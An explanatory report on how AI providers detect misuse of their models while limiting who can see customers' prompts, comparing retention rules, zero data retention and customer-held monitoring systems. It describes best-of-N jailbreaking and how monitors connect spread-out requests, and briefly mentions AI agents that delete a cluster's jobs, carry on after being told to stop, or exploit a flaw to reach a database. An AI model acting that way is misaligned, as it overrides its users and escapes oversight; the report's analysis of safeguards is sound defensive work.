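# Detecting misuse of AI services without exposing users' data to outside monitors

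## Who can see AI traffic, and what monitoring for misuse involves

Companies that offer AI models as a service monitor the traffic for misuse. Software flags suspicious exchanges, staff review some of them, and the company warns or cuts off customers it finds at fault. This monitoring relies on users' prompts and the model's responses, which can also contain private information such as a patient's history or the terms of a merger. Anyone monitoring for misuse therefore has to decide who reads which text and what happens to it afterwards.

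AI providers look for many kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid threats, work on weapons (including biological and chemical ones), breaking into others' computer systems, fraud, the sexual abuse of children, and many lesser offences, such as academic cheating. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found an attacker using AI to check whether security products had recognised his malware and to rebuild it automatically if they had, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of scammers in Cambodia who posed as a dating agency to entrap young men in Indonesia. OpenAI also warns account holders about misused API keys, the secret strings that identify a program to the service. Someone who steals a key can use the service at the owner's expense.

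These kinds of misuse leave very different traces. A monitor can identify a known image of child abuse from a single file. A thief with a stolen key may request nothing objectionable, so the only signs are a jump in volume or activity at an odd hour. An intrusion may consist of requests that a hired security tester would also send.

AI traffic can contain several kinds of secrets. Lawyers' communications with their clients enjoy legal privilege, a protection from disclosure in court that a lawyer can put at risk by letting outsiders read them. Health organisations in the United States need a contract called a business associate agreement before they pass patient records to a vendor. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that one customer asked how to get such a contract when a new model required sending prompts to an additional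 company. Engineers paste in source code and unreleased designs. Private users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, express fear and anger to it, which OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges can look much like a threat.

### One request, from the desk to the model

Suppose a lawyer at a bank pastes a draft settlement into the bank's AI assistant and asks for a summary. The assistant is the bank's own software, but it sends the request to a model that runs in a cloud company's data centre. A third company developed the model.

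The bank can read everything, because its software handles the text before encrypting and sending it, and can keep a copy. If the bank had bought ChatGPT Enterprise instead of building an assistant, it would have much the same access. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes conversation logs that a workspace owner can make available to the firm's compliance tools, including chats that the employee has locked with a PIN. OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days, but the employer can download them continuously and keep them for as long as its own policy allows. OpenAI built the feature for regulated customers in finance, health care, law and government, who have their own record-keeping duties. On the smaller ChatGPT Business plan, OpenAI gives administrators usage statistics but no automatic view of a colleague's chats.

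OpenAI encrypts traffic between its customers and itself (OpenAI, 2026), so a telephone company on the route can learn where the data went, when, and roughly how much there was, but cannot read the words. That protection ends at the computer that runs the model. An ordinary model computes on unencrypted text, so the computer has to decrypt the prompt first, and the company that controls the computer is technically able to read it. Encrypting the stored copies does not change this as long as the same company holds the keys.

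Which company can see a bank's prompts depends on how the bank bought the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out other firms' models through a service called Bedrock. The developer gives AWS a copy of the model, and AWS runs it in accounts that the developer cannot access. Microsoft similarly promises that customers' prompts to OpenAI models on its Azure cloud do not reach OpenAI. When a bank buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, the developer operates the service and handles the text.

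Who can see customer traffic on Bedrock has changed at least once. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 there in June 2026, customers had to agree that their prompts and outputs would go to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have staff review them. InfoQ noted that the data had stayed inside AWS for every earlier model on Bedrock, and one German practitioner called the change a deal breaker. AWS's *Data retention* now states that AWS keeps the traffic for up to 30 days, AWS staff do any human review, and Anthropic does not receive the content.

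Google and Anthropic describe data handling for the same model on Google's cloud somewhat differently. Google tells customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic, while Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools examine the logs there, but customers cannot tell from the published terms whether they do.

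Who counts as an outsider depends on whose traffic it is. The cloud company and the model developer are both outsiders to the bank's traffic, and auditors and governments are outsiders to the developer's. The lawyer may well consider the bank's own compliance department an outsider. An arrangement that shuts out one of these parties can leave another's access unchanged, and customers do not always notice which party they have shut out. In 2024, Casey Flaherty wrote that he had been wrong to assume that buying AI from Microsoft was like buying storage from it, because the fine print allowed Microsoft employees to review prompts (relayed in eDiscovery Today's *Microsoft Employees Might Review*, 2024).

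### The ordinary process of abuse monitoring

Microsoft describes its routine for OpenAI's models on Azure in four stages, and other large providers do something broadly similar.

Monitoring begins with classifiers that check each prompt and response for categories of harm, such as hate, sexual content and violence, and give each finding a severity level. A filter can use the same findings to block a response immediately. Microsoft stores no text for the filtering itself.

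Then the system looks for patterns across a customer's use. It measures how often harmful content appears and how severe it is, and looks for signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get a model past its own safeguards). A customer with many severe findings or repeated suspicious conduct gets a higher score. This second stage exists because single exchanges can mislead. One violent prompt is more likely to come from a novelist than from a murderer. OpenAI described a similar approach to organised misuse in a 2025 report, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, saying that it "focuses on patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions."

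Pattern detection is limited because a company can only find patterns in traffic it handles. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that the people behind such operations combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models at different stages. A provider may therefore see only one harmless-looking part of an operation.

Review is the third stage. Microsoft may have another AI model check a sample of the flagged prompts and responses and confirm or reject the finding; the monitoring system does not store text for this check. An employee may step in when the automated reviewer is not confident enough in a complicated case, or when none is available. Microsoft does store text for these human reviews, separated by customer and kept in the customer's own region. Employees may open only material that the system has already flagged or tied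 to a suspicious pattern. They retrieve it one request at a time from a secured workstation, and a manager must first approve each access. For services in the European Economic Area, these employees work there. How long the text stays in the store is less clear. Microsoft once stated a limit of thirty days, but Simon (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a question on Microsoft's customer forum, pointed out that the figure had disappeared.

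The last step is enforcement, in which Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or end the service if the abuse is severe or continues.

OpenAI follows a tighter timetable for business customers of its GPT-5 model, whose requests it sorts by level of risk. A customer that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error message and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. A bank with thousands of employees could therefore lose access because of one person's misuse. To avoid this, OpenAI recommends that customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, so that it can block a single user without learning their name. The identifier is a code that stays the same for each user, which the customer makes by hashing the user's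 email address or staff number. Hashing is a one-way scrambling that always turns the same input into the same output. Anyone with a list of the bank's email addresses could still hash each one and look for a match, unless the bank adds a secret of its own before hashing.

Public chatbots get a more intrusive kind of review. When OpenAI's systems flag a ChatGPT account or conversation, trained reviewers read the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and consider any relevant behaviour over time. The justification is that a classifier can catch alarming words but miss what the person meant. This context includes a good deal of text that no classifier flagged.

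Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one for every nine or ten appeals. The number of bans is a poor measure of dangerous misuse, because it also includes bans for breaching Anthropic's ordinary terms and for using Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. About five in six came from hash matching, in which software compares a file's fingerprint with those of known images. No other kind of misuse on the list has a ready-made catalogue of known examples.

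### Default logs, and the customers who opt out

Review requires stored records. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for all use of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. It keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or someone else from harm. The logs may contain prompts and responses as well as the classifiers' outputs. OpenAI counts those outputs as metadata, but producing them requires processing the text, unlike recording the time of a request.

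Customers with sensitive data can apply for an exemption. Under what OpenAI calls Modified Abuse Monitoring, it leaves customer content out of the abuse logs, but some features still store conversations on its servers so that the customer can continue them. Zero data retention (ZDR) also keeps customer content out of the abuse logs, and it restricts this other storage too. Under either arrangement, the customer takes on responsibility for making sure that its users follow OpenAI's rules. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported an open dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over whether providers can safely offer ZDR with their strongest models.

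Both exemptions have limits. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review regardless of the customer's settings. After written notice, it may also withdraw the exemptions for a particular customer and model if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It may then keep any content its classifiers flag and have staff read it.

Azure has its own modified abuse monitoring, under which Microsoft neither stores text for human review nor lets employees read it. Automated review may continue as the exchanges pass through, but Microsoft acknowledges that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. If the automated review finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to turn human review back on, or limit the account. A bank that opted out to protect its clients' papers could therefore have to choose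 between exposing them to human review and having its account limited, based on a finding that no person has checked.

### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

Providers' privacy promises tend to answer one question and leave the impression of having answered several. It helps to take four of them separately.

A provider that promises not to store text may still inspect all of it. Azure's filter, for example, examines every prompt and keeps none. Other providers do store text, for up to 30 days with OpenAI's API and, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, 55 days with the Gemini API.

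A stored record may be readable by the provider's staff, only by its software, or by the customer. For Google's most restricted Gemini model, human access depends on the customer's contract. Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's own cloud environment. Customers who signed a negotiated master agreement are exempt from human review by default, and Google describes their logs as meeting zero-retention standards even though the logs exist. For customers who accepted the standard online terms, Google employees may read the prompts that its classifiers flag.

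A monitor's output can reveal information about a user even after the provider has deleted the text, as when a flag links a named laboratory to possible weapons work. Providers may also keep the output longer than the text. For its commercial products, Anthropic keeps flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Providers can also share outputs without sharing content. Under the rules in an earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stored no prompts but could pass anonymised classifier statistics to the companies that had developed the models.

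*Who can the provider tell, and who can demand data?* Providers report child abuse material to NCMEC, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees a credible and imminent danger to others. Governments can also demand data. Anthropic explains that a US agency can ask a company to preserve a user's records for 90 days while the agency seeks authority to obtain them. It can also request content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, or limited information about a user's identity through a National Security Letter. A company cannot hand over data it has already deleted, so its storage practices limit what it can disclose.

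When Fable 5 first came to Bedrock, the security researcher Chris Farris warned European customers that Anthropic, as an American company, would hold their data within reach of American legal requests. AWS has since taken over both the storage and the human review, which keeps the prompts away from Anthropic's staff. But AWS is also an American company, so the change does not necessarily put the data out of reach of those requests.

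## Retention: does detecting misuse require stored conversations?

Not storing prompts is the surest way to keep them out of reach of a court or a thief. Before June 2026, many business customers had bought this option from Anthropic. Anthropic then withdrew it for its strongest models, arguing that it could not catch the most serious misuse without a month of records.

### What zero retention promises

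Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider processes a request, returns the answer and keeps neither. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes prompts and responses as "analyzed and discarded rather than stored". Because of this analysis, a ZDR customer can still have a request blocked or lose an account. The analysis traditionally takes each prompt in isolation, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026).

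The promise not to store conversations may not cover other records generated by those conversations. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advised buyers to ask separately about logs, metadata, telemetry (automatic reports on how a system is running) and safety signals. A provider could keep any of these and still truthfully say it stores no prompts.

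Two other promises sound similar to ZDR, but under both the provider may still store the text. One is a promise not to train on customers' data. Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, but it also had a rule under which it stored that data for 30 days. The other is a promise that no human will read the text. Software can still search the stored records, and a court can order the company to produce them. ZDR is stronger than either promise in one respect, because nobody can later train on or read text that no longer exists.

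### The argument from distributed misuse

Anthropic has made its case for retention in help pages, a risk report and a product announcement. The argument comes down to four steps:

1. An attacker can spread serious misuse over many requests, sessions and accounts.
2. A check that looks at one exchange and then discards it cannot join the pieces.
3. So someone must keep a record of the exchanges for a time.
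4. So the provider must keep the conversations.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation had an independent one per cent chance of working, at least one of 300 attempts would succeed about 95 per cent of the time. A check on any single attempt would nearly always find a request that the model had refused.

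The second step needs qualifying because models do not retain earlier requests, so a chat program normally resends the whole conversation with each new message. A check on the latest request can therefore cover everything the user has written in that conversation, even under ZDR. It misses anything the user wrote in other conversations or from other accounts.

The third step is sound, but it doesn't establish how long the record must last or what it must contain. A monitor with a memory of about an hour could spot a burst of near-identical prompts, but an espionage campaign may take weeks, so detecting one could require a longer record. The argument doesn't support 30 days in particular.

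The fourth step does not follow from the earlier ones, because it adds the claims that the record must be the full conversation and that the provider must hold it. A provider might instead keep only numerical features calculated from each exchange. Or the customer might hold the text while the provider's software searches it, which is the idea behind Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and one form of OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. When news of Anthropic's plan came out, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) distinguished the question of whether a mandatory copy exists from the question of where it is stored.

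There are still reasons for the provider to hold the records. If the customer is the attacker, he would otherwise be keeping the evidence against himself. A campaign that runs through several customers' accounts leaves part of its trail with each of them. But these are reasons to distrust some customers, and they need their own defence, because the fact that misuse is spread out does not justify them.

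### Four requests about one company

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios an example of misuse that no single exchange reveals. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect.

One account might send four requests over ten days. The first asks how a published flaw in a brand of remote-login software works. The second asks for help using job advertisements and public web pages to work out which products a particular manufacturer uses. The third asks how remote-support tools reconnect after a computer restarts, and the fourth asks which events a common security product records by default. A system administrator might send the first, a salesman the second, a help-desk technician the third and an auditor the fourth. Together, the requests suggest a plan to break into the manufacturer's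 systems, keep access to them and avoid detection.

To illustrate how much joining the requests adds, suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an intruder, and that intruders are ten times as likely as other users to send each of these requests. One such request raises the odds to about 1 in 10,000, which is too low to justify looking at the account. All four would raise the odds to about 1 in 10 if they were independent, but they are not. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, may send all four in an ordinary week, so the true odds are lower, perhaps much lower.

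Under zero data retention, a classifier could pass each of the four requests, and the service would discard each one before the next arrived. To connect the requests, a monitor needs some record of the first three when the fourth arrives. Short labels such as "software flaw" and "remote access" might be enough if one account sent all four. If the requests came from four accounts, the best link might be the manufacturer's name, which is in the text but not in those labels. Storing the text also lets an investigator go back to the first request with a question nobody had thought of when it arrived.

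### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can buy Fable, while Mythos is available only to approved partners. From launch, Anthropic applied the 30-day storage rule to both models on every platform that offered them, including Bedrock. Consumers noticed no difference because Anthropic already stored their conversations, but the rule affected organisations with ZDR. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warned them that it overrode their agreements for any traffic to the new models, with no opt-out. They could keep ZDR only by staying on older models or by setting up a separate workspace for the new ones.

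Besides best-of-N jailbreaking, Anthropic cited state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, patterns that it said classifiers can detect only by looking across many requests. Forrester listed reducing false positives as another purpose. This helps users, since the surrounding requests can clear a penetration tester as well as expose an intruder. Forrester also observed that the 30-day window matched a White House framework under which companies voluntarily share new models with the government before release, and suggested that safety monitoring and government visibility had become "adjacent concepts". The matching number is weak evidence for this, because the framework covers access to models, not to customers' conversations.

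Axios reported that Anthropic, in its August risk report, conceded that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it, but called it essential for catching attacks that span multiple requests. Accepting that risk is some evidence that Anthropic believed its own argument, but it does not make the fourth step valid.

Regulated customers objected strongly. Willing reported that banks, health care providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted internal use of them. She attributed this partly to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The GDPR does not forbid storing data for 30 days, but it requires a lawful basis for processing the data and storage for no longer than the purpose needs. Even where the law permits storage, a company that has told its clients that no supplier keeps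 their data could not send that data to the models without contradicting what it told them.

Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important, and summarized their complaints in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. For these customers, taking on another company that stores sensitive data meant notifying clients, rewriting contracts and meeting internal rules on storage and audit. Many also had to control exactly who saw certain material, such as privileged legal papers, drug-safety reports and information not yet public, and wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff. Most of these complaints concern who holds and reads the records. Banks have long monitored their own employees, and Anthropic says the customers generally accepted that keeping data has security value.

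OpenAI previewed its alternative on 19 August. A day later Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm that customers would be able to keep the data on their own infrastructure, though the 30-day period was likely to stay, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. At the start of September Anthropic announced the new system and gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it was ready. Anthropic kept the retention requirement as the default and made an exception for these customers, although Willing's headline described the requirement as dropped. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* noted that the June policy still applied to subscribers outside the enterprise plans.

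By November 2026 the rule had become a standing policy for what Anthropic calls Covered Models: models whose abilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if someone misuses them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, namely versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. The main terms are these:

| Matter | Terms in force in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Storage | At least 30 days by default, on every platform, then automatic deletion |
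| Longer storage | During a safety investigation, or where the law requires it |
| Interim ZDR | For eligible customers on the Fable models, for their own internal business applications |
| Products built on Claude | Some may offer ZDR to their own eligible business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic |
| Checks that continue under ZDR | Real-time classifiers, the usage policy and enforcement |
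| Withdrawal | Anthropic may change or end the ZDR arrangement, including in response to misuse |

Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic describes the interim arrangement as a bridge to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta on 24 November.

The exception is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of retention as "essential". For nearly three months before the beta, Anthropic let selected customers use the same models without the records it had said it needed. Limiting the arrangement to internal applications partly explains this, because a bank's own staff are easier to identify than the public users of an app. But the limit offers little protection if someone steals the bank's key, and Anthropic cites stolen credentials as one reason for retention.

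The wording on access has loosened as well. In June, Anthropic wrote that employees could not see a conversation unless its systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. It also said that reviewers' tools prevented copying and downloading. Anthropic's current page omits the sentence about copying. It says that nobody on staff can read retained conversations by default, and gives a flag for potential harm as one example of when a reviewer may. The page also allows Anthropic to keep material past 30 days if an automated system has flagged it. The June text required a safety investigation, and the list of Covered Models still does. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic could keep a harmless request past 30 days just because it set off a classifier.

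### What stored records have caught

Plenty of public evidence supports the first step of the argument. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group of Chinese-speaking operators targeted roughly fifty organisations. They ran intrusions, reconnaissance and malware development at the same time, and saved target lists and stolen passwords so that they could resume the campaign in each new session. Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties and media ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

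It is harder to show that only stored records revealed such campaigns. Anthropic describes in detail what the Hunan group did and says that it banned the accounts, but it does not say what first drew its attention. Some of the activity, such as an AI agent harvesting passwords inside somebody else's network, was also blatant enough that a real-time classifier would have had a fair chance of detecting it from a single exchange. In that case, stored records would still have been valuable for tracing the rest of the campaign, but that is a weaker claim than the one in Anthropic's help pages.

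These operators also used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the 30-day rule does not cover. Anthropic found only one case in the report that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that was distillation, the use of a model's outputs to train a rival. The stronger safeguards may have worked, the models may have been too new, or some misuse may have escaped notice. Anthropic caught the other operators under terms that still let eligible customers choose ZDR, so the cases show that misuse lasts for weeks but not what compulsory retention added.

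Stolen credentials provide better support for the rule. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security writer's reading of the company's report, highlights a passage about attackers who used a customer's compromised account or key against that customer's own systems, data, employees or customers. Anthropic said it had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. The company is directly claiming that checks on single exchanges failed, and the claim concerns the business customers for whom ZDR exists. But it is reporting its own successes, and "several" attacks are limited grounds for storing a month of everybody's conversations.

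Detecting a stolen key does not always require stored text either, since a jump in volume may reveal the theft. But the hacktivist mixed his requests with those of the keys' legitimate owners, which makes the number and timing of requests less useful for detection and their content more useful.

Stored records can also help when a monitor has failed. From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from the contractors who rate Claude's answers ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of flags, so nothing reached a reviewer. About 50,000 people took part in about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later used a newer model as the classifier to check retained transcripts. Excluding deliberate safety testing, it flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. This check would have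 been impossible if the text had been discarded. But a 30-day store would have preserved only about the last of those eleven months, so if this case supports retention at all, it supports keeping records for much longer than 30 days.

In another incident from the same risk report, an AI agent working for an Anthropic employee deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs. According to ai.rud.is, it has no record to confirm this because neither the employee's use nor the agent's was monitored.

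OpenAI's published cases of operators who switch between AI models also support the first step, but a month of one company's logs would not show what those operators did on another company's model.

### What the records cost

Storing conversations increases how much an intruder can steal. Someone who breaks into a zero-data-retention (ZDR) service and goes unnoticed for a week can copy at most that week's live traffic. If the service keeps a rolling 30-day store and the intruder can reach and decrypt it, they can also copy the previous 30 days, for a total of 37. Eligible organisations can add encryption keys that they manage themselves, which helps against an intruder who copies the disks, but less against one who takes over the system that decrypts the records for analysis.

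Employees and contractors are a risk too. Anthropic limits review to a small approved group and records each access in a log that reviewers cannot alter. The log makes snooping easier to prove, but only after the reviewer has read the text. A company also has to trust its suppliers' staff. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that in 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. They reached no customer data, but the access remained open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

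Legal demands from a lawsuit or an investigation can also override the 30-day limit. The provider may then have to keep safety records it meant to store only temporarily, and a judge may later open them for reasons unrelated to misuse.

Storing conversations can breach a duty of confidentiality even if nobody ever steals, reads or demands the records. A law firm, for example, may have promised its clients that no outside company will store their papers. The firm may not even control whether they are stored. Forrester warned that any software supplier could switch to a Mythos-class model overnight, before its customers had assessed the change. A firm that had refused Fable 5 for its own lawyers could then have its clients' documents stored for 30 days because its document-search supplier had adopted the model.

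## Custody: keeping the records or the monitor with the customer

Most of the complaints from banks and law firms about Anthropic's 30-day rule were about who would hold the records. In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offered similar solutions, in which the customer would store the conversations and the provider's software would search them for misuse. Wells Fargo described this division in Anthropic's announcement: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

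The provider normally holds the records, so it decides who can open them, and thieves and courts must go to it to get them. It also runs the detection, so it decides what counts as suspicious. If the customer holds the records instead, someone who breaks into the provider's systems finds no archive, and a law firm can tell its clients that no AI company is keeping their documents. But a firm that used to keep no logs of its own now has an archive that an opponent in a lawsuit can request.

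Under customer custody, the provider still receives live prompts, because the model has to receive a prompt to answer it. Cognition, which sells AI programming agents, said in the same announcement that under the new system "customer data and identities never leave our side", but that can be true only of the stored records.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026. With all of its controls switched on, a bank's request goes through these steps:

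1. The bank sends a prompt to Claude, and real-time classifiers check the exchange as they always have.
2. The prompt and response go into storage that the bank rents from a cloud company, such as Amazon S3. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.
3. The bank encrypts the records with its own key, sets the rules for access and logs each use.
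4. Automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the bank's credentials.
5. If they find a worrying pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The bank can collect it from its own storage or through an API, and feed it into the software where its security team gathers other alerts.
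6. The bank's own staff look up the underlying conversations and decide what happened.

A Safety Case may also concern an AI agent that nobody meant to misuse, such as one that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database.

Pogorelec reports that on Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the safeguards instead of Anthropic, and all the data stays in the cloud company's environment. A bank that uses Claude this way still has an outside company's software reading its records, but that company is Amazon or Google.

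Customers can choose customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separately, and each is off by default. A company could therefore truthfully say that it uses EFS even if Anthropic still stores its conversations. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

The full arrangement also makes some features unavailable. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that the service refuses new batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests at once for later processing, and does not run the AI agents that Anthropic hosts. Requests that use Anthropic's file storage or have Claude run code on Anthropic's servers may go through normally, but their data falls outside the arrangement and Anthropic keeps it under each feature's own rules. A bank that has set up EFS correctly could therefore still leave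 documents with Anthropic if one programmer uses one of these features.

The same documentation has a broader exception, under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement". Anthropic reserves the right to keep a flagged session's inputs and outputs for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). The exception refers to ZDR and health-data arrangements in general, and it is unclear whether EFS is exempt. If EFS is not exempt, the exception conflicts with the promise that Anthropic keeps no copy, for the very conversations a customer would most want to control. A customer would need to settle this in its contract.

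In the November public beta, EFS covered Anthropic's own platform, including the version sold through AWS, as well as Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft's Foundry was still to come. Pogorelec's list of launch platforms omits Claude Enterprise, the workplace chat product, which Anthropic had promised to support. Only eligible organisations can join.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

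OpenAI had previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August. PSP keeps the older checks on single exchanges and adds a search across related ones. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists what the company hopes to find with it: people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research, and agents that carry on after a user has told them to stop.

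The first steps are much like those of EFS. The customer keeps the content on infrastructure it controls, and automated systems scan it for patterns. When they find one, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, not the flagged text, and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates using its own records and can choose to share some of them with OpenAI, for instance to appeal.

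The most important difference between the two systems is therefore who learns of an alert. Anthropic describes flags that go directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there". OpenAI tells the customer and also keeps enough information to act alone. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, cites Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, who says that under PSP the customer holds the case and the provider holds the alert. He was contrasting PSP with Anthropic's 30-day rule, since Anthropic had not yet announced EFS. Under EFS, the customer holds the case and apparently the alert too.

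"Apparently" is needed because Anthropic does learn something about customers with ZDR. It still keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. These results may cover only single exchanges, as the older checks did. The EFS announcement leaves open whether Anthropic also gets a record that a Safety Case exists. If it does, the two systems are more alike than the companies' descriptions suggest.

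OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September. By late November, its developer documentation described "ZDR with PSP" as available and included a setup guide for it. The arrangement is for approved business customers that provide their own storage and meet further technical requirements. Consumer ChatGPT plans are unaffected, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that they never had ZDR.

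### Private Retention and Safety Retention

In August, OpenAI also said it was developing a second form of PSP for customers who did not want to run their own storage. OpenAI would store the content encrypted with keys that the customer controlled. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of the keys, so they could not read the text.

The November documentation describes a similar arrangement, "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", previously called "Eyes Off". OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no person reviews it unless the law requires it. The description does not mention customer-controlled keys. The legal exception also fits poorly with such keys, because a company without the key could not review the text on its own, even under a court order. The documentation's wording alone therefore does not establish that Private Retention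 gives the protection OpenAI described in August. OpenAI refers readers to Appendix A of its PSP white paper for more detail, and customers can look there for an answer.

Private Retention also differs in who chooses it. OpenAI presented the August version as an option for customers. In November it reserved the right to declare a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer after giving written notice. That customer's content then goes into the encrypted logs. It is unclear how much content is logged, because the general description covers "customer content" without a limit, but a passage about one interface refers to flagged content and a sample of requests.

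As mentioned earlier, OpenAI can withdraw a customer's exemption over a severe risk and have staff read flagged exchanges. It calls this separate override "Safety Retention". Unlike Private Retention, which may store more text, Safety Retention exposes text to people.

The table compares the arrangements, with every EFS control switched on.

| | EFS | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention | Safety Retention |
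|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where stored content sits | Customer's cloud account | Customer's infrastructure | OpenAI's infrastructure | With OpenAI, flagged content only |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer | Not stated | Not stated |
| What software reads it | Anthropic's or the cloud company's monitor | OpenAI's monitor | OpenAI's monitor | OpenAI's classifiers |
| Who receives the alert | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | Not stated | OpenAI |
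| Who reviews the content | Customer's staff | Customer's staff | No OpenAI staff, unless the law requires it | OpenAI's staff |
| Who can suspend the account | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

OpenAI's exception for suspected images of child sexual abuse applies under Private Retention too.

### How software can read what its maker cannot

Both companies promise that their software will analyse text their employees cannot see. This is possible, but not with encryption alone, because the monitor, like the model, needs readable text.

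In a common cloud design, the customer's key stays inside a key-management service, and the customer gives one monitoring program permission to use it. When the program asks to open a record, the service checks the permission, logs the request and allows the decryption. The readable text then stays in the program's memory for as long as the analysis takes. If the customer withdraws permission, the program can no longer open any records. Neither company's launch announcement describes its design in this detail, but any system in which the customer holds the key and the provider's software reads the records has to do something similar.

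The promise thus concerns access by people. Pogorelec accurately says that, with EFS, only automated monitoring systems have access to the content on the provider's side. But people write and update those systems. An engineer with enough authority could release a version of the monitor that copied out the text it was reading. The customer's log might show nothing odd, because it records that the monitor opened a file but not what the monitor did next.

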